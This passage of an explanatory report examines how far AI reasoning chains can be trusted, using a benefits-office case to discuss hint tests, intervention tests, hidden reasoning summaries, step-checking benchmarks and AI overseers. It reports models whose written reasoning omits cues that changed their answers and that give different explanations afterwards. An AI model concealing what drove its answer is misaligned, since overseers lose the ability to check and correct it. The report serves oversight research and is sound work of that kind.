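The correction also applies only to the version of the system and the kind of case it was measured on. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, further training cut a model's overconfidence from 52 points to under 5, so an office that kept its old correction after such an update would discount confidence figures that were now nearly accurate. The same problem arises when an office changes supplier or gives the system a new task. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98 percent confidence, it was right about 97 percent of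 the time on charts and 83 percent on documents. An office that has tested only one of these cannot tell from that test how accurate a 98 percent answer is on the other.

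## Whether a reasoning chain reports what produced the answer

Suppose again that an earlier caseworker's note in the woman's file, "probably ineligible", tipped the system towards refusing her claim. A reviewer can't detect this from a reasoning chain that mentions only her income, but researchers can test for such influences by planting the note themselves.

### The hint test

Researchers call this experiment a hint test. The benefits office could run one in four steps:

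1. The system decides a batch of past claims whose files contain no notes.
2. It decides the same claims again with "probably ineligible" added to each file.
3. Staff keep only the claims on which the recommendation changed from "grant" to "refuse".
4. They count how many of the reasoning chains for those claims mention the note.

If 40 recommendations changed and 14 of their reasoning chains mentioned the note, the acknowledgement rate would be 35 percent. The office should also run the original claims a second time, because some recommendations change between runs without any cue.

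Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models questions with a misleading feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains didn't mention them. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the chain stays roughly the same while the answer changes, so the written reasoning can't be the only route from question to answer.

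In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, planting six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain is complete. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models use the cues more often, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

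Young repeated the test on 12 newer and older open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public). Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the cues were written text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning chain acknowledged relying on the cue in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted the rate.

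### How the count depends on the judge and the cue

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Anthropic's 39 percent. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The gap is too large to treat either number as a fixed property of the model, and a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), reaches the same conclusion.

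The table compares two ways of scoring the same cases. In the first, the judge decided whether the chain depended on the cue. The second accepted any chain that contained certain keywords, and three other models voted on the rest.

| Planted cue | Cases where the answer moved | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
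| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but the judge counted only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A mention alone may be enough for a caseworker, because she then knows that the earlier note exists and can ask whether it should have counted.

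The type of cue matters under both methods. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The note in the woman's file resembles the first two cues in the table, an earlier answer and an expert's opinion, which have the lowest rates according to the judge.

The hint test also excludes cases where the cue didn't change the answer, which make up most of the data. According to *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite the cue in 67 to 76 percent of cases, and many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. The omission may be harmless, because a cue that had no effect doesn't belong in the explanation. But the cue could also have made the model less sure of its answer without changing it, and the hint test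 can't detect that.

A caseworker could ask the system whether the note influenced it, but the evidence is mixed on whether models answer such questions truthfully. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) covers more than 9,000 cases on 11 models, which almost never mentioned hints unprompted but admitted to them when asked. The experiments in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed hints inside the model's own reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The models followed these hints but usually gave a different explanation afterwards. Even an admission is weak evidence that the note influenced the answer, since a model may admit to seeing a note that made no difference.

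### Deleting or altering steps

Intervention tests change the reasoning chain instead of the question. Researchers delete a step, insert a mistake or cut the chain short, then have the model answer from the altered chain. If the answer changes, the part they changed probably contributed to the original answer. Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023 and found that answers depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

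More recent models show the same variety. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) ran removal tests on four models, with 100 invented questions per task. On film reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, removing one element changed the answer 28 to 35 percent of the time for Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5, it changed the answer at least 66 percent of the time on every task, and 100 percent of the time on reviews with a single signal.

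The paper concludes that MiniMax depends on its written reasoning, partly because its accuracy without any was zero. But random guessing would score above zero on questions with only a few possible answers, so the model may have failed to give a usable answer when it couldn't write out its reasoning first.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Suppose the office deletes the step that adds the woman's foreign pension, has the system finish from the remaining text, and still gets a refusal. The note in the file may have caused the refusal, and the pension step may have had no effect. But the fourth step still gives her income as 340 euros, so the system could have taken the total from there. It could also have found the pension in the file and added it again without writing that down. Or the deletion may have lowered the probability of "refuse" from 95 to 60 percent without changing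 the recommendation. Only the first explanation would make the original chain misleading.

The office could get a clearer result by changing the pension in every step so that the total came to 300 euros, below the limit. If the system still refused, the arithmetic on the screen would seem much less likely to be the reason, although the contradiction between the new figure and the file might have caused the refusal. If removing a step changes the answer, the result is also ambiguous, because the model doesn't normally write chains with missing steps and the unfamiliar format alone may have changed it.

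Hint tests and intervention tests often give conflicting results for the same chain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80 percent of the chains did not mention the cue that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. A chain can therefore omit the cue and still influence the model's answer.

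### Informative without being complete

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a model. To test whether a cue works through the chain, they separate two effects. Let x be the question and x′ the same question with the cue, let c and c′ be the chains the model writes for each, and let p be the probability it then gives to the cued answer. Averaged over questions,

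Direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Researchers measure the indirect effect by giving the model the question without the cue, together with the chain it wrote when the cue was present. In the benefits office, staff would remove the note from the file but keep the chain the system wrote with the note there. If the system still leans towards refusal, the note has affected the reasoning, perhaps by leading the system to count a doubtful payment as income. The caseworker wouldn't learn about the note from that chain, but she could still see the doubtful payment and object to counting it.

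When the cue was a professor's opinion, its indirect effect through the chain was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. When the cue was an answer hidden in metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, so the chain was closer to a justification written afterwards. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that chains omit the cue because statements in a chain are usually useful to the model, and mentioning the cue may not be.

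Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and found that one model had almost a 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor's opinion in at least one of 16 chains. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But the chance over 16 chains would also be about 90 percent if each chain had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor (1 − 0.87^16), and a caseworker normally sees only one chain.

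The strongest evidence that chains can be informative comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the chain as a scratchpad. METR chose mathematics questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright. Others had to be worked out, such as an exchange of emails in which the answer was the solution to a brainteaser plus four.

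METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything down. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that a model could decode only in writing, METR found three in which the chain plausibly neither showed the decoding nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's, since a chain would pass if it worked through the clue's arithmetic but attributed the numbers to a dream. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of mentioning that they used a clue, even when the clue was complex.

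For a reviewer, it may matter more whether someone reading the chain can tell that a clue was used. METR had OpenAI's o3 read each question and chain without seeing the clue. The model identified 99.3 percent of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of genuine solutions, a likelihood ratio of about 26. It caught about 99 percent even when the clue needed no written work. But if one chain in 100 relied on a clue, only about 21 percent of the flagged chains would have relied on one.

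These results probably don't apply to the note in the woman's file. METR's models couldn't solve the problems themselves, so a chain that reached the right answer without a valid derivation had an obvious gap. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. The words "probably ineligible" need no decoding, and the system can easily write an ordinary income calculation that ends in a refusal. The findings are more reassuring for a claim with five pensions in three currencies, where the system probably needs the written steps to reach a total.

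How much a chain reveals can also change between versions of a model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), reasoning chains are a less reliable guide to GPT-6 Astra's behaviour than they were to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### What the reviewer loses with a summary

Most of these experiments used the raw chain, which a reviewer often can't see. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming interfaces return only a summary of the reasoning, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the summary, and that in 9 of 18 chains by Claude Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics, the hidden text gives the answer before deriving it. If a summary presented the derivation first, the reviewer couldn't tell that the answer had come before it.

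A reviewer who sees only the text of the final answer may miss even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue. Words related to the cue appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer text in 55.4 percent of these cases, in both in 32.4 percent, only in the answer text in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. Models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B never used the words in its answer text, although they appeared in 93 percent of its chains. Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the answer text in only about a fifth of cases.

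The 55.4 percent may be too high. Young's keywords included "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a long chain that has nothing to do with the cue. But this can't explain why an expert's name or a leaked answer so often appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

Suppose that an earlier caseworker's note decides the recommendation on 10 percent of the claims that contain one, and that the system never mentions a note that made no difference. At Young's rates, the full chain would mention a decisive note 87.8 percent of the time and the answer text 32.8 percent. If a caseworker found no mention of the note in the full chain, the chance that it had decided the recommendation would fall from 10 percent to 1.3 percent. If she read only the answer text and found no mention there, the chance would fall to 6.9 percent. The office can calculate these figures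 only for an influence that someone thought to test.

### Why a visible fault and a clean chain differ as evidence

A reviewer can investigate a visible fault without knowing whether the chain is faithful. The woman's income appears as both 310 and 340 euros, and the caseworker can check both figures against her payslips and pension statement. If 310 is correct, she is under the limit of 320 euros and the stated reason for refusing her no longer holds, whatever produced the refusal. Measuring how often such faults accompany wrong answers takes different experiments.

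A clean chain gives a caseworker less to check. At best, it gives a valid argument for the refusal from the facts it lists. It doesn't rule out that something else drove the answer, and the note may have influenced which facts the system listed. A caseworker who wants to rely on the argument therefore has to compare it with the whole file, including any documents the chain doesn't mention.

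## Whether faults in a reasoning chain predict a wrong answer

The more often faults like the two conflicting income figures accompany right answers, the less they should raise the caseworker's estimate of the chance that the woman's refusal is wrong.

### Anomalies that a reviewer can check

| Anomaly | Example from the benefits office | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Wages of 250 euros and a pension of 45 add up to 305 | The chain |
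| Contradiction | Weekly income is 310 euros in one step and 340 in another | The chain |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Income of 290 euros is below the limit of 320, so the claim fails | The chain |
| Missing step | The total includes a child allowance that the rules exempt, and no step deducts it | The rulebook |
| Unsupported premise | The income includes rent from a lodger, but no document mentions one | The case file |
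| Claimed check that never happened | The text includes "checked the tax register", but the system made no query | The system's log |
| Unusual length or repeated changes of approach | A claim with a single wage takes 60 steps and switches between "grant" and "refuse" four times | Chains from similar claims |

A reviewer who has only the text can find only some of these faults. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models fail on familiar puzzles, distinguishes similar faults by having one model split each reasoning step into a premise and a conclusion. A second model then checks the premise for unsupported assumptions and misrepresented evidence, and the conclusion for fallacies.

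### How well models find a faulty step

Most measurements come from mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a step is valid. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that 12 open-weight models had written to problems ranging from grade-school sums to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Three experts had to agree, and the researchers dropped about 30 percent of the solutions because no three agreed even after five had annotated them. A model under test has to identify the same earliest wrong step. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so a model that approves every solution scores zero.

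In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results: 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are all lower than o1-mini's, but the two teams used different prompts and differ on whether a true but poorly justified step is an error. Those differences are probably enough to explain the gap, since models are unlikely to have become worse at checking in two years.

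*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using stronger models' mistakes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and annotators spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. A checking model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on these solutions. The weaker checkers failed by approving almost every step. One accepted a general claim that Gemini had proved for only one input.

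GPT-5 was the best checker. It flagged 93.7 percent of the faulty solutions and 14.3 percent of the sound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.6 for a flag and 0.07 for no flag. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports similar results from a cheaper arrangement. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, run with several different prompts, missed 14 percent of faulty proofs and wrongly flagged 14 percent of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.1 for a flag. The wording of a single prompt changed these rates a great deal. Telling a model to be extremely sceptical made it catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

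The human labels can also be wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed the apparent false alarms raised by GPT-5-mini and stronger models and found that most were real errors the annotators had missed. Published false-alarm rates for strong checkers may therefore be too high.

Different checkers can also make the same mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labelled 200 proofs with the help of Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The four new models each labelled every step correctly in 72 to 80 percent of these proofs, but all four made mistakes on the same 26. Some of the original labels may be wrong, because Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample of steps with the two most common mathematical error labels and judged 43 percent of them sound. If the labels are right, a second opinion from another of the four models would not have helped with any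 of the 26.

There is less evidence outside mathematics, and an overall accuracy figure can mislead. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols in biology, a checker that called every step correct would be right 88.5 percent of the time without finding any errors.

### Right answers from faulty chains

A caseworker wants to know whether the answer is wrong, but a likelihood ratio of 6.6 only describes how well GPT-5 recognises a faulty chain. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in the solutions for nearly all wrong answers and many right ones. The share of right answers with a faulty step rose steeply with difficulty. The paper's counts for both groups are enough to calculate how strongly a fault indicates a wrong answer.

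| Problems | Right answers with a faulty step | Likelihood ratio of a real fault | Likelihood ratio of a flag from an imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 3.5% | 29 | 5.5 |
| Competition (MATH) | 18.8% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 32.2% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 51.8% | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The last column assumes that a checker would have GPT-5's hit and false-alarm rates on all four sets, which nobody has shown. On that assumption, a flag with a ratio of 5.5 would raise the chance of error on an overseas claim from 32 to 72 percent, while one with a ratio of 1.7 would raise it to 44 percent.

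The models that wrote these solutions are old, and newer ones may produce fewer lucky answers. But a benefits decision has only two outcomes, which makes it easier to be right by accident. A system that miscalculates an income of 290 euros as 250 still correctly recommends "grant".

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found the same pattern without relying on human annotators. They trained small models only on valid chains for artificial word problems, in which every quantity and its dependencies are known, so a program could check the models' reasoning. On problems with 15 operations, the maximum in the training data, 0.5 percent of right answers came with an invalid chain. The share was 7.5 percent at 20 operations and 31.6 percent at 23. Even if every wrong answer had an invalid chain, an invalid chain would be about 200 times as likely with a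 wrong answer as with a right one at 15 operations, but only 3.2 times as likely at 23.

At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid chains, but none of those chains contained an arithmetic error. The program could not parse 352 of them, and 14 had other faults visible in the text, such as using a symbol before defining it. The other 384 passed every check of the text and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. A benefits system would make the same kind of mistake if it compared a claimant's rent, instead of income, with the income limit when both were 290 euros.

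The models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the 31.6 percent is not an estimate for a real office. The direction of the change is more useful. As problems grew from 15 to 23 operations, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 58 percent and a fault became weaker evidence of a wrong answer. If the same holds for benefit claims, a caseworker assessing a claim outside the reliability envelope should start from a higher chance of error and give each fault less weight.

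In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues trained models on corrupted or irrelevant reasoning chains. These models kept writing invalid chains but did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and often did better on unfamiliar problems. The researchers infer that chains help for some reason other than their apparent meaning.

The newer study, also co-written by Kambhampati, supports only part of this. Scrambling the start of each training chain hardly affected accuracy, even though none of the resulting chains was valid. But models trained on chains from unrelated problems did well only on short problems. On problems with 20 operations, they got 16.5 percent right, compared with 83.3 percent for the model trained on valid chains. Always answering zero would get 15 percent. The content of a chain evidently matters for hard problems, although a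 good deal of damage to it can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

Missing steps are also common in chains that reach right answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classifies chains from a test with whole-number answers. In 434 of 697 chains with wrong answers (62 percent), the answer did not follow from the visible text. Of 80 right answers on items above a model's measured capacity, 30 (38 percent) came with no actual counting. These categories are only roughly the same fault, but the two rates suggest a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

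### Why a fluent chain from a false premise passes

A system might misread 120 euros a month on a pension statement as 120 euros a week. It adds weekly wages of 230 euros, gets 350, and recommends refusal because the total is above the limit of 320. The sum is correct, no figure changes between steps, and the refusal follows from the total, but the claimant's actual income is about 258 euros a week, which is below the limit.

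An internal consistency check tests whether the steps agree with one another. Valid steps from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion without contradiction, unless the chain also contains the true figure or something that implies it. For example, if a model wrongly calculates x as 2 instead of 3, all its later algebra can still follow the rules. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators to identify only the earliest error, partly because steps that build on an error can be valid.

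A caseworker could read the refusal ten times, or give the text to a second model, and find nothing wrong. She has to open the pension statement to find the mistake. An office that can check only part of each chain should therefore start by comparing the premises with the documents, because software can check the sums.

### Length, hedging and changes of approach

Software can also count steps and changes of direction without understanding the claim. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Assuming the bell-curve model of signal detection and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the corresponding likelihood ratios are 2.8 to 4.8 for open-ended mathematics and 1.1 to 3.2 for multiple choice. A choice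 between granting and refusing is closer to multiple choice. Length also separated right from wrong answers less well for all eight models when the researchers applied it to a different kind of question.

What counts as a long chain depends on the model. On one question about a convoluted sentence, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that DeepSeek reached the right answer after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning and Claude after 601. Models can also differ in whether longer chains go with success or failure. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), a Gemini model took more steps when it solved hard programming tasks than when it failed, while DeepSeek-R1 took fewer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed little relation between steps and success. *U-Space* (2026) finds that the lengths of right and wrong chains overlap too much for length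 to show whether a particular chain is right.

A reasoning chain may be long simply because the question is hard, but some evidence suggests that false starts also contribute to errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compares ten reasoning models and finds that the share of steps in abandoned lines of argument predicts errors better than the chain's length or the amount of review. Deleting the abandoned parts raised accuracy.

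Rechecking alone should not alarm a reviewer. Models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposed an answer about eight times per chain on average, and around 87 percent of the time the answer stayed the same throughout. Long chains also normally contain waste. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), human annotators judged only 73 percent of the reasoning in such chains useful.

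The timing of a change seems more informative. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 of one small model's reasoning chains on competition mathematics problems. An isolated correction near the start was often compatible with a right answer, while wrong answers more often had serious reversals clustered near the end. For the benefits office, a system that corrects a misread payslip in its second step is less worrying than one that switches from "grant" to "refuse" and back just before it answers.

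The evidence on hedging is thinner and mostly indirect. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), models put forward untested hypotheses more often in failed chains than in successful ones, and did so later, on average 47 percent of the way through compared with 35 percent. A difference of that size between averages helps little in judging a single claim. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gets better results from a numerical measure of the model's uncertainty, with an AUROC of up to 0.801 after only 300 tokens of grade-school mathematics, but a caseworker who sees only the text does not have that measure.

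### An experiment with AI overseers

An office could also have a second AI system, an overseer, read each recommendation and an account of how the first system checked the case. Many people worry that an impressive account would make the overseer miss errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five models and 19 tasks built from Yelp reviews.

In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that is affordable and has good food and service. The overseer sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from reviews and a recommendation, which either meets every criterion or fails exactly one. If it fails one, the excerpts always include the evidence, which in this case is a complaint about an 80-dollar meal.

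The experiment kept the recommendation and evidence the same and varied the account that came with them. There was either no account, a four-step summary, a longer text that went through each criterion, or that longer text plus a claim to have re-examined the criterion that the wrong restaurant fails. The experiment also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable.

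The accounts did not hide errors from the overseers, who rejected 99.3 percent of the wrong recommendations with no account and 100 percent with the most elaborate one. They named the right criterion in 98 percent of these rejections. But longer accounts made some overseers reject many more correct recommendations. The table gives the false-alarm rates of the three most susceptible models with no account and with the most elaborate one. The likelihood ratios are calculated with a hit rate of 100 percent.

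| Overseer | False alarms, unlabelled evidence | Likelihood ratio | False alarms, labelled evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 1.7 → 1.0 | 25% → 65% | 4.0 → 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 1.9 → 1.3 | 26% → 54% | 3.8 → 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 2.7 → 1.7 | 5% → 30% | 20 → 3.3 |

Qwen rejects almost everything when the evidence is unlabelled and the account is the most elaborate, so its rejections are uninformative. Its confidence does not help either, averaging 94.4 percent when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 percent when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it made the same mistake.

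With unlabelled evidence, accuracy across all five models fell from 80 to 70 percent, while sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.4 to 2.7. The overseers could tell right recommendations from wrong ones about as well as before, but they needed less evidence to reject a recommendation. The exact d′ values deserve little weight because, with hit rates near 100 percent, they depend heavily on the statistical correction for perfect scores.

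Labels helped because the overseers often could not identify which restaurant a review was about. Their explanations cited this problem for about 60 percent of the false alarms on unlabelled evidence, and for none after the excerpts were labelled with names. About half of the remaining false alarms came from treating a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it. These are the models' own explanations and may not be the actual causes, but the drop in false alarms is a measured effect of the labels. A benefits office could likewise label every excerpt with the person, employer and period it refers to.

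Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were much steadier. Their false-alarm rates on unlabelled evidence rose from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent, but Chen and colleagues could not distinguish either trend from chance. Both models come from Anthropic, while the three susceptible ones are open-weight models from other developers, so five models are too few to tell whether size, training or something else explains the difference.

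Chen and colleagues think claims of checking, not length, caused the extra rejections, partly because the longest account was no worse than the one before it. They did not test a long account without such claims, so length could still have contributed.

Other checkers are too lenient. When models checked their own answers about medical images in *Verification Mirage* (2026), the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher if the answer was wrong than if it was right, so they erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Pandit and colleagues saw the same leniency in weak checkers of proofs. One likely reason for the contrast is that the restaurant tasks showed the decisive evidence in plain words on the screen, whereas a checker of scans or proofs has to work out what is wrong. An office therefore cannot assume that its overseer will be too strict or too lenient, and has to measure how often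 it makes each kind of error on the office's own claims.

### What planted errors cannot show

Because Chen and colleagues planted the errors, they knew which recommendations were wrong. But their near-perfect hit rate applies to errors that break one criterion and that a visible excerpt contradicts. In a benefits file, the decisive document may be missing, or the overseer may misread it the same way the first system did.

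Planted errors are not always easier to find than natural ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four new models on PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions into which a language model had inserted mistakes, and the models located the first mistake in fewer than half of the cases. Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make themselves. In their study, natural errors also varied in difficulty, with checkers catching Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

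Researchers also cannot use planted errors to measure how often faults and wrong answers naturally occur together, because they choose which chains contain a fault. An illegible document, for example, might cause both a muddled chain and a wrong recommendation, while other faults might not affect the answer. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, since an office can use ordinary recommendations that staff have confirmed as correct.

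The benefits office already has 50 natural errors from its test, 32 of them on overseas claims. To estimate the hit rate on overseas claims, it could run its anomaly check on the reasoning chains for those 32 and count how many are flagged. If the check flagged 19, the observed hit rate would be 59 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 76 percent.

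## Experiments on people shown an AI's track record or confidence

If the benefits office displayed the system's 32 percent error rate beside every overseas claim, caseworkers might catch more of the wrong recommendations. Or they might reject more recommendations overall, including correct ones. To tell which happens, an experimenter has to separately measure how people respond to correct and incorrect advice.

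### Measuring reliance with a first and a final answer

In the usual design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used this order. The review separates reliance, which is what people do, from trust, an attitude they usually report in a questionnaire. The two can differ, for example when a person has to follow a system they distrust.

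Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, measures over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations followed by a wrong final answer, and under-reliance as the same share for right recommendations. Two further rates cover only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

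Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a caseworker records her own decision on each of the 100 overseas claims before she sees the system's recommendation, and never changes a decision that the system agrees with. The system is right on 68 claims. She first gets 20 of these wrong and then corrects 13, so her relative AI reliance is 65 percent. The system is wrong on the other 32 claims. She first gets 20 of these right and keeps her answer on 7, so her relative self-reliance is 35 percent. By following the advice, she corrects 13 mistakes and makes 13 new ones, so she ends with 32 errors, the same number she started with and the same number the system makes alone.

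Her over-reliance is 78 percent (25 of 32) and her under-reliance 10 percent (7 of 68). An office that recorded only how often she agreed with the system, 86 times in 100, would not learn either rate. These invented rates are fairly realistic. Among the 52 people in Johnson's experiment, median relative AI reliance was 61 percent in one group and 67 percent in the other, and median relative self-reliance was 42 and 33 percent, respectively.

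### Overall accuracy and the record on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, argue that doctors need to know how an AI system performed on earlier cases like the one in front of them. They base this on an experiment with 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. They report that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

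The experiment appears to be one that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had already described in *Beyond Predictions*, which has the same number of participants and the same five conditions. The participants were American adults recruited online. Their task, which was not medical, was to read a short table of facts about a person, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and decide whether that person earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. After 10 practice cases they judged 40 more for a bonus of up to 4 dollars, and they learned after each decision whether it was right.

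One group worked without the AI. The other four saw recommendations from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right on 32 of the 40 cases. One of these four groups saw only the recommendations, another was also told that the AI was right 80 percent of the time, a third also saw the AI's confidence in each recommendation, and the last also saw its overall accuracy and its accuracy "for similar individuals".

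To produce that last figure, the researchers trained a separate decision tree to predict where the random forest would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and the screen displayed the share of each group that the forest had classified correctly. The tree predicted the forest's mistakes with only 66 percent accuracy.

The researchers also deliberately chose the eight cases with wrong advice. The AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both below 80 percent on four of them, which gave participants a warning, and both above 80 percent on the other four. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the study's fitted models for a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

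| Participants saw | Correct decisions | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice, figures below 80% | Accepted wrong advice, figures above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Recommendation and confidence | 82.5% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Recommendation, overall and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 97% | 47% | 91% |

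These results support only part of the 2026 paper's claims. Confidence helped at least as much as the similar-case record. Both displays also made people more likely to accept wrong advice when the figures were high. People accepted that advice less often with the similar-case record than with confidence (91 against 94 percent), but the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance. People could hardly have taken the record as a warning in those four cases, because the researchers had chosen cases where it was reassuring.

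The gains in accuracy were small. Accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 80 percent, so the two best groups beat the AI by at most about one decision in 40. They scored significantly higher only than the people who worked alone, and the researchers had recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. With about 55 people in each group, chance could easily explain the 1.9-point difference between the group shown overall accuracy and the group shown the similar-case record, so the experiment is weak evidence that one display is better than the other.

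The acceptance rates are more informative. When the figures were low, both displays made people less likely to follow wrong advice and more likely to follow right advice. In the benefits office, a similar-case record could alert a caseworker to the refusal of the woman with the foreign pension. But it would be reassuring on all 18 routine claims that the system got wrong, so the caseworker needs some other sign of error there.

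### Learning where a system fails

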